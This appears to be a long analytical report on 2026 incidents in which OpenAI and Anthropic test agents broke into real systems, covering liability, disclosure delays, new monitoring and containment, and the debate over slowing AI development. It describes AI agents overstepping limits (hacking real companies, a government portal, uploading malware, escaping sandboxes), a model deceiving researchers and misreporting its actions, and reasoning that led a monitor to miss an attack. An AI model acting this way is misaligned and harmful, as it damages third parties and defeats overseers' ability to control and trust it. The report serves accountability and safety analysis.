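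In response, OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights, and held back its largest planned training run. It is moving risky tests into more strongly isolated sandboxes and cutting their routes to the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The staff on call on 27 June had let the test continue. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

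American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage people from making them. It would likewise be unfair to hold these changes against OpenAI. But it does count against OpenAI that it already had one of the main tools, chain-of-thought monitoring, and didn't use it on this test.

OpenAI has not said why its staff let the June test continue, who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence, or what monitoring the test would have cost. Forlini noted that the report also leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which would show whether it had told them to stay away from outside systems. METR and Redwood can't fill these gaps because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. State officials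 may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and California's lawsuit could force the company to hand over internal records.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July its staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. They stopped all hacking tests that day, and by 24 July they had found three cases in which a model had entered real systems.

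All three came from exercises run with Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. In each exercise, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. Like OpenAI, and for the same reason, Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it uses on its released models. But Claude did not have to break out of anything to get online, because the connection was already open.

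In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, the invented company in the exercise shared its name with a real one. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the invented company's systems, found the real company on the internet, and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Anthropic said this case had the most serious impact of the three. In September it reported that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

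Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It spent most of the run trying to open the account it needed, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's automatic defences removed the software after about an hour. By then 15 real computers had run it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software for threats. One of these computers leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database. Early on, the model had written that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued that the internet it was using must be fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

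The remaining case involved a research model that Anthropic has not released. After failing to reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one company's online application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped. Anthropic first presented this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when its researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

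On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but at first it could reach only two. Neither had noticed anything. Anthropic has not named any of the organisations, and none appears to have published its own account, so outsiders cannot compare their losses with Anthropic's description. Irregular told Axios that it was still carrying out its own investigation and that it appreciated Anthropic's openness (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

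### A fourth case and a changed explanation

In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access, which the July search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic screen picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further case of similar severity.

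Anthropic published these results in September and said it had already notified everyone affected. A review by Claude is less reassuring than a human review would be. In the same investigation, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic also took back part of its explanation. In July it had said the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been misled about its surroundings and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

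Two experiments with Mythos 5 led to this change. In the first, researchers took the tool results from the model's run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly treated them that way only about 1% of the time. In the second, researchers restarted the model from points in the run after adding further evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to write that the target might be real, but no less likely to attack. It gave up its planned upload only after an unmistakable statement that the systems were live. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

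The September explanation makes the question of negligence harder for Anthropic than the July one, which was that the models were sound and the connection was faulty. The new explanation is that the models tended to keep going when they should have stopped. Anthropic had noted milder forms of both faults in its earlier published assessments, but its tests before release had not revealed how severe they were.

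### The case against Anthropic

The danger was foreseeable in general terms. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic reported in April that an earlier Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox when researchers told it to try. The model then messaged a researcher and published details of its escape online. The incident showed what a Claude model could do with an internet connection, though not that a model would leave a test without being told to. Anthropic gave models of similar ability thousands of exercises in which they were told to attack.

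The missing precaution was a simple check, before the exercises began, that the test computers were actually cut off from the internet. Anthropic listed this check first among the measures that might have prevented the incidents, followed by watching the test records as they came in. Although the risk in any single run appears small (the July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500), one check could have protected every run in the same environment.

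An instruction to leave other systems alone would have taken even less effort, but it would have been much less effective than closing the connection, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four cases. When researchers inserted such an instruction immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when they inserted it three steps earlier. The exercises lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single sentence at the start could not have given much protection.

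Anthropic's failure fits Mensch's argument better than OpenAI's does, because ordinary containment would have stopped the Claude models. OpenAI had tested its containment, but its agents got through it in May and again in July. OpenAI's more significant omissions were in monitoring and in its response to warnings.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the intrusions as they happened. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, stressed this in a letter to Amodei on 2 September, writing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). He counted about three months between the earliest case, then thought to be from April, and its discovery. Counting from the January case, the longest delay was roughly seven months.

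Anthropic has conceded much of this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, where it needed several. It also describes a security drive that began in April and took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work. The drive overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments. Such an effort suggests that Anthropic was not careless, but since it had decided its models were dangerous enough to require one, it had every reason to look at the tests in which it removed their safeguards.

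### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's best defence is that it searched for intrusions itself. Neither of the two organisations it first reached had noticed one, and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. It went public a week after the search began. It later disclosed the January case, corrected an explanation that had been too favourable to its models, and published the record of the Mythos 5 run, which it considered the most worrying. None of this undoes a careless test, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was hiding its negligence. Anthropic's record on this point is better than OpenAI's.

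Anthropic also moved quickly to fix the problems. It paused its hacking tests and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and to ensure the tasks can be solved. The instructions must now forbid the model from using the internet, whereas the old ones only told it that it had no access. Tests resumed under these rules.

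Anthropic might add that Irregular's environment was at fault. That would matter in court, where the two companies could dispute their shares of the blame, but it is a weak excuse for carelessness, since Anthropic supplied the models and chose to run them without safeguards. Anthropic did not press the point, and wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The novelty of the behaviour is a weaker defence for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because leaving an internet connection open by mistake is an old kind of error. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, and The Decoder reported in the summer that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that two disclosures in nine days were too few to establish an industry pattern,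 but enough to show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. If other companies ran their tests in much the same way, Anthropic may have met the standard of its industry, but, as in the case of the tugs without radios, that does not settle whether it took reasonable care.

In his letter, Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual internet traffic from the tests before 23 July, whether either company kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He also asked whether anybody had warned Anthropic of the danger. By his account, Anthropic's reply in August did not fully answer these questions. The agreement between Anthropic and Irregular might show which of them, if either, was supposed to check the connection. METR may learn more than Casar did. In September it signed an agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation of all four cases, initially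 for eight weeks, under which employees may share confidential information.

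## OpenAI's failures and precautions in September 2026

In September, OpenAI was still rebuilding its test systems after the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, a research model found a way onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it investigated. On 24 September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June. On 28 September, the day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release of its next model.

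Mensch could rely only on what was public when he spoke, and that did not include the research model or the pause.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks | Summer, after the Hugging Face break-in | 18 August |
| A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | After the interview |
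| OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |
| OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Mid-November |

### What the agent did in Australia

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions like those users ask. In June it asked an experimental model, which it never meant to release, how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures. According to OpenAI's statement, the model then found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and read technical information and source code there while still looking for the answer. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the statement.

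The service offers downloadable statistics through a public interface that needs no login, as Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) stressed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that its model had made the server run instructions sent through this interface. A server with such a flaw carries out a stranger's commands as if they came from its own staff. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI, too, found no evidence of access to medical records.

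OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. Agents found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. In New South Wales, a model sent requests through a public crime map and got back operational logs and configuration data. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. Only the Medicare case is clearly a break-in, but the failed attempts at the institute make it harder to treat that case as isolated. They show that more than one of OpenAI's agents tried to get past access controls when the task was only to look up statistics.

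Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern", according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. After OpenAI apologised, he called the company very constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported.

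### The late warning

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while going through old records after the Hugging Face incident, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Press reports put the delay at 84 days, counting from the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect its agent's intrusion for about eight weeks, and after discovering it, the company failed to tell the Australians for almost four more weeks.

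OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Yet the email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and went to a public inbox. Altman had also met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the matter. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection.

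Australian officials also lost time. According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on the Guardian's reporting, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security and intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also point to delays in Canberra. These delays don't excuse OpenAI for the weeks before it wrote, and a phone call to the right office would probably have reduced the government's delay.

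OpenAI's description of the damage changed too. On 24 September it acknowledged that the model had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese alleged that the model had also written files to an internal server, but Novaknown noted that OpenAI's account did not corroborate this. Four days later OpenAI acknowledged the written files, along with the commands and the credentials, so the government's version had been the more accurate one. OpenAI's investigators had known of the intrusion for about six weeks, though they may have only just established these details.

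OpenAI made the apology in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, so Mensch could have read it before his interview. OpenAI also promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

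### The September pause

On 20 September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting an incorrect setting to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave this account on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarised it the same day.

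OpenAI seems to have first written publicly about the episode on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Two days before Mensch spoke, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned a recent pause in training to the Associated Press, but this was probably the two-week pause of the summer, which the company had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

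The August announcement makes the September failure more embarrassing. OpenAI had described new network controls, designed so that a single compromised program could not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access, and said much of its research remained on hold until it could move to the new set-up. A month later, a wrong setting let a model get online. Either the model was already running in the new set-up and the design was flawed, or OpenAI had let it run in the old one before the fixes were in place.

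### The new controls

The biggest change is that OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, in what it calls "an offline world". This is the kind of containment Mensch recommends. Under this rule, the agent working on the question about skin medicines could not have reached an Australian government server.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their environments. In October it reported that they had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer, with added protection), reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better to discover these weaknesses in a test than after someone has been harmed. But the results cast some doubt on Mensch's view that engineering can substitute for slowing down, because OpenAI built these barriers at considerable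 expense after a serious incident, and its models still got through some of them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

Monitoring has therefore become more important. OpenAI's monitors now cover all activity by its frontier research models. If one of these models reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output also halts if that system itself goes down.

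The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. Under OpenAI's August targets, an alert could take up to 30 minutes to go out after the monitors detected something, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore have had an hour before the 35 seconds began. The automatic pause removes that wait when a model gets online, which is probably the case where the delay matters most.

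OpenAI has also added a review that a model and its safeguards must pass before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can use it. For training, OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Safety cases are already used in aviation and nuclear power, and they require the developer to show that it is safe to continue.

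OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also dated 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet a working rule. Readers could not have known that OpenAI's own training was on hold when it published the paper.

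### The cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, took actions beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Geo News (2026), in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, also described weaknesses in staying within authorised limits and reporting its actions accurately.

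These weaknesses made the summer's incidents possible and hard to detect. A model that goes beyond its task may break into something, and if it also misreports what it did, the people checking its work may not find out. It was reasonable to hold such a model back, and OpenAI did so before any customer had used it.

OpenAI gave a brief public explanation, telling CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). In November, the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI appears not to have published the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the standards were or how far short the model fell.

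GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High on its own scale, and High both for biological and chemical risks and for its capacity to speed up AI development. OpenAI can thus release a model that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, provided it is satisfied with the model's behaviour and safeguards. The cancellation left OpenAI without an improved version for only a few weeks longer than planned, and in the meantime it could sell GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had launched earlier in September.

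### How careful was OpenAI?

The four questions about foreseeability, precautions, detection and disclosure have rather different answers for the portal and for the September escape.

The intrusion in the Medicare case came more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, although the September date given by Constantin makes it look like a failure to learn from that break-in. OpenAI did have some warning, since an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. But a question about medicine spending looks far less dangerous than a hacking test, and a careful developer might have treated it as routine.

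The missing safeguards are harder to excuse. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had run without the full set used in its public products. The reason for removing safeguards in a hacking test does not apply to a search for health statistics. OpenAI could fairly answer that an unfinished model has not yet had all its safety training, but monitoring works from outside the model and can be in place before that training is finished.

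OpenAI estimated the burden of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing needed to run the monitored models. Suppose a training run uses $1 million of such computing, so monitoring adds $200,000, and monitoring would stop half of all intrusions before they did harm. If a typical intrusion did $2 million of harm, monitoring would be worth paying for only if the chance of one during the run was above 20%. If it did $100 million of harm, a chance of one in 250 would be enough. The harm from the Medicare intrusion was probably near the low end of this range. But OpenAI had put the agent on the open internet and could not know beforehand which server it would end up in, so it should have considered the more harmful cases too.

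OpenAI found the intrusion itself, and Services Australia appears not to have noticed anything. That counts in OpenAI's favour, although eight weeks is a long time. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test that deliberately gave models internet access, and models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond its scope. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the institute's monitoring picked this up three days after the test began, and that staff contained it within about an hour. OpenAI handled disclosure to Australia poorly, as it admits.

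The September escape was much easier to foresee. By then OpenAI knew about both the Hugging Face break-in and this kind of mistake. In July its testing partner Irregular, which also ran the tests in which Claude models got out, had told it that a misconfigured test had left OpenAI models connected to the internet. One of them had attacked a real website whose address matched that of the fictional target. OpenAI published this about seven weeks before its own configuration error and promised to review how it set up outside tests. Having just seen a wrong setting lead to a break-in, OpenAI had good reason to check all of its own settings.

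OpenAI's other precautions worked better. Monitoring detected the model, and OpenAI stopped the work. Developers use several layers of containment because any one of them may fail, so a failure that the next layer catches is weaker evidence of negligence than one that nobody notices. EconoTimes' summary mentions no outside victim. But other developers waited a month or more for a warning that might have led them to check their own settings. Altman appealed to the United Nations Security Council three days after the escape.

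### Carelessness and pretence

The simplest argument for Mensch's charge from the events of September is that a careful company would not have kept having accidents after July. The record supports this argument less well than the headlines did. Of the two access failures, only the September escape came after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's monitors caught it. The late warning to Australia also came after July and is the clearest lapse of the month, but it concerns OpenAI's honesty and speed more than its control of agents.

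Even so, Mensch's remark was not unreasonable on the day he made it. He could see that an agent had entered a government website and that the site's owner had heard about it 84 days later. OpenAI had since detected an escape promptly and halted its work, but it had not told anyone, so it can hardly complain that a rival judged it without its best evidence.

The pause and the cancellation are much stronger evidence than speeches about danger that OpenAI was not just pretending to worry. Leaving the most capable models untrained for 11 days is expensive, and in August OpenAI had already complained of "great cost and delays" to its research from the earlier safeguards. Cancelling a product on the eve of the company's developer conference is not an obvious publicity stunt either. The September pause is the stronger evidence of the two because it was private, and a company that stopped work only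 to impress the public would want the public to know.

However, OpenAI could have paused its training and cancelled the model out of self-interest, without much fear of what AI might do to the world. By September, the European Commission, members of Congress and state officials were all asking about the summer's incidents, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Another break-in would have been extremely expensive. A model that ignores its limits and lies about its work is also a bad product. These precautions would still count as care, since negligence in law depends on what precautions a company took, not why it took them.

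A critic can also reply that OpenAI became careful only after its failures became public. This objection has some force. Staff let a test run on after an alert on 27 June, before anyone outside knew of a problem, but OpenAI stopped its most important work after an alert on 20 September, when it was under public scrutiny. The contrast strengthens the case that OpenAI took too little care before July. It does not show that the later precautions were insincere, because a company that had really learned from Hugging Face would have behaved the same way.

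Internal records of the more than 80 escapes alleged in California's lawsuit could help show whether OpenAI's caution came from learning or from outside pressure. If OpenAI also stopped work after escapes in the spring that no outsider knew about, scrutiny cannot fully explain its caution. If it let work continue after every escape until the Hugging Face incident, the critic's reply becomes much stronger.

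## The call to slow down and the dispute over motives

Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking his own industry to improve its models more slowly. The debate that Mensch called a cover for negligence was mostly about this request and whether the people making it could be trusted.

### Why Amodei wanted a slower pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must also increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align their models (train them to behave as intended) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training.

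He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. As AI does more of the research, each generation can arrive sooner, which leaves people less time to study it. If a developer needs six months to find a model's serious faults but has a stronger model after four, it will still be studying the old model when the new one is ready.

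Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a worry rather than the result of a calculation.

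Amodei also wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He and Mensch differ most on this point, as Mensch blames particular companies for what their agents did, while Amodei treats the agents' behaviour as a problem for every frontier developer. The summer's events partly support both views. OpenAI and Anthropic both left out precautions they could have taken, but their agents also did things that neither company had trained them to do.

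A slowdown is useful only if someone uses the extra time. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

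That estimate can also be disputed from the cautious side. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, Amodei's plan would allow too little time.

### Evaluators, coordination and the waiver

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside "embedded evaluators" ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

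In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan needs the evaluators because of a problem that senior staff at several AI companies had described in July. They signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both slow down. Each still does better by racing if the other slows, and loses badly if it slows while the other races. If neither can check on the other, both race. An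 evaluator who can see training runs from the inside makes a promise to slow down more believable.

Competitors that agree on limits may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

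It is uncertain how much of this work needs a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. A court is unlikely to object if a company warns its rivals about a flaw in a shared test environment. It is more likely to object to an agreement to hold back better models for six months, because customers would otherwise have had those models sooner. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was already enough to distinguish the two.

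At the end of November, Amodei moved further towards legislation, outlining a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considered a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

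### How far Altman and Musk agreed

The day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that OpenAI supported coordinating an industry-wide slowdown with its rivals, and hinted that talks had begun (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of concerns about the safety of the latest models, though he hinted that the business was not ready either.

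Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" but did not accept Amodei's view of the law. He said on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

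Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Press accounts of Musk's position include little beyond his agreement that developers need to pace themselves. By mid-September the four companies had not publicly committed to common answers to the harder questions of who measures the pace, what limit applies and what happens to a company that exceeds it.

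### Objections in Europe and Washington

Many European objections concerned self-interest. In *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described the idea of a slowdown as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called it "totally self-serving" and said the American companies wanted to keep others dependent on their services. Mistral had made a similar complaint on 15 September.

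Whether a slowdown would keep the leaders in front depends on its design. Suppose models could be scored on a single scale, with a leader at 100 and a follower at 70. If an agreement held every company to 10% improvement a year, after two years the leader would be at 121 and the follower at about 85, widening the gap from 30 points to 36. If the limit applied only to the leader and the follower improved by 30% a year, the follower would reach 118 in the same time, almost level. Lescure's objection therefore holds only against the first design. Amodei's proposed limits on frontier companies could take either form, and he didn't help his case by writing that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

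Members of the Trump administration also questioned the companies' motives. Sacks had already attacked Amodei's ideas in August. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks compared them to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that license American drivers and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Constantin reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

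Lehane's remark confirms that some companies were coordinating, but not that they did so to frighten people. The loudest warning that month came from Coxon, who attacked OpenAI and Anthropic by name. A company running a publicity campaign before a share sale would hardly have chosen that message.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the more specific charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He was concerned that a few large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and receive an exemption from competition law. On this view, the plan would be faulty even if everyone involved were honest, because those companies would benefit from the rules they wrote and the inspectors they chose.

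Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, developed the point about inspectors. Amodei had cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He argued that an evaluator working at Anthropic by invitation, and earning much less than the engineers at the next desk, may well end up applying for a job there. He thought the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had approved the energy company's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

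Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it could not veto reports by the embedded METR staff, though it could require narrow redactions. This answers part of the objection, because a report the company can't block is worth more than one it can, but it doesn't answer Karpf's point about legal force, since Anthropic chose the evaluators. Amodei's call for governments to require evaluators, which he repeated in November, would go further if the law also let someone other than the company choose them.

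Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German AI company Black Forest Labs, said that enforcing a gap between big companies and new entrants "on the basis of arbitrary thresholds" would chill open innovation at or near the frontier. A threshold decides which models a rule covers. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to count but only roughly related to danger, so one model may exceed the threshold while a better-designed and more dangerous one stays below it.

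Thresholds can also protect small companies by exempting them. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 4% without an exemption. Brooks's objection is therefore strongest for companies just above a threshold, or for those that would have to stay below one to survive.

Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, said the slowdown debate did not matter to European companies because they first had to catch up. Germany's digital ministry likewise considered stopping AI development unrealistic because Europe needs technology of its own. This is a reason for Europe to want its own models, but it has no bearing on whether those models are safe. European companies that catch up with the leading developers will also face their problems, including agents that can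 break out of tests.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, accepted one part of Amodei's plan and rejected the rest. He endorsed independent evaluators inside AI companies but wrote, "It's not time to slow down but to accelerate." His company had suffered the summer's best-known break-in, so he had good reason to want outsiders watching the source of that break-in. His platform also depends on people releasing new models. His position is coherent because inspection and pace are separate questions, and Mensch would need to say something similar if he wanted both to prevent negligence and to keep building.

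### The antitrust suit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and damages of three times their proven losses, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. No court had certified that class by 3 October, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

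The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Stan reported that their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they trace the coordination back to the July staff statement.

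The plaintiffs may find it difficult to prove an agreement. Companies may make the same choice independently, and executives who publicly call for the industry to slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, but it does not show whether the companies discussed the speed of development or only safety methods.

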